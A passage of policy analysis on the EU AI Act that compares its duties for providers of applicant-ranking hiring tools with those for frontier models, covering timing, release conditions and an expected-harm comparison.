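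Hacker and colleagues would separate the definition of systemic risk from the choice of which models to regulate. They also cite the legal scholar Palumbo's concern that vague definitions delegate a great deal of political discretion with little democratic basis. The Code gives much of that discretion to companies, which decide how dangerous a model may be.

Mixed aims aren't unusual in legislation, and some duties serve them all. A company has to keep records, report incidents and protect its model from tampering whether the concern is bias or a pathogen. With a single process, the company also avoids writing two reports on the same model.

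The Act's mixed aims cause trouble when they conflict. A higher compute threshold would help smaller competitors and the market, but it could leave more of the dangerous models without duties. Publishing a model's parameters would let independent researchers study its bias, but it would also let criminals remove its safeguards. In both cases, officials can use the Act's aims to justify either choice. The scholars' criticism is most convincing here, because the Act doesn't rank those aims.

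### A hiring tool and a frontier model

The table compares the Act's duties for the provider of a tool that ranks applicants, which could reject someone unfairly, with its duties for the provider of a frontier model, which could cause a catastrophe.

| | Hiring tool | Frontier model |
|---|---|---|
| Main duties in the Act | About eleven: risk management, data checks, documentation, logs, human oversight, accuracy and security, quality management, conformity assessment, registration, monitoring, incident reports | About nine: notification, two kinds of documentation, copyright policy, training summary, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports, security |
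| When they begin to apply | December 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |
| First formal step for a new product | Before sale | Often before training |
| Condition for release in the Act | The tool must meet the requirements and pass a conformity assessment | None stated |
| Further condition in the Code | None | No release if the company finds the risk unacceptable |
| Who decides before release | The provider | The provider |

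The number of duties is a poor guide to which harm the legislators took more seriously, because the count depends on how one divides them and a single duty to reduce systemic risk can take more work than all the hiring tool's paperwork. A frontier developer that sells its own hiring tool may have both sets of duties, because the two apply together (*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, 2026).

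The timing of the duties seems to favour the view that catastrophe comes first. The better evidence is that notification can be required before the frontier model exists, which makes most sense if the legislators thought that waiting until release could be too late. The frontier model's duties are also already in force while those for hiring tools are delayed, but that isn't evidence of a ranking, because the delay had administrative causes.

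The Act's controls on release, however, are stricter for hiring tools than for frontier models. It is illegal to sell a hiring tool that hasn't passed its conformity assessment, though the provider usually carries out that assessment itself. A frontier developer must evaluate its model and reduce the risks, but the Act contains no explicit test that the model has to pass before release. Such a test appears only in the Code, which applies only to companies that choose to sign it. Authorities can order either product off the market later, but that would help a rejected job applicant more than the victims of a pandemic that a model helped cause.

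Judged by expected harm, the frontier model should face a stricter condition for release than the hiring tool. Suppose the hiring tool wrongly rejects 50,000 people a year, and the frontier model has a 0.01% chance each year of killing 10 million people, or 1,000 expected deaths a year. The two harms would be equal only if one death were as bad as 50 unfair rejections, and most people would consider a death far worse than that.

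The most likely explanation for the difference is that the legislators already had a procedure for hiring tools. Conformity assessments come from product-safety law, where engineers can describe what a safe product has to do. Nobody in 2023 could write a comparable test for a frontier model, so the legislators required providers to investigate the danger and left the standard for release open. The binding text subjects frontier models to scrutiny earlier than hiring tools, but it sets a firmer condition for selling hiring tools.
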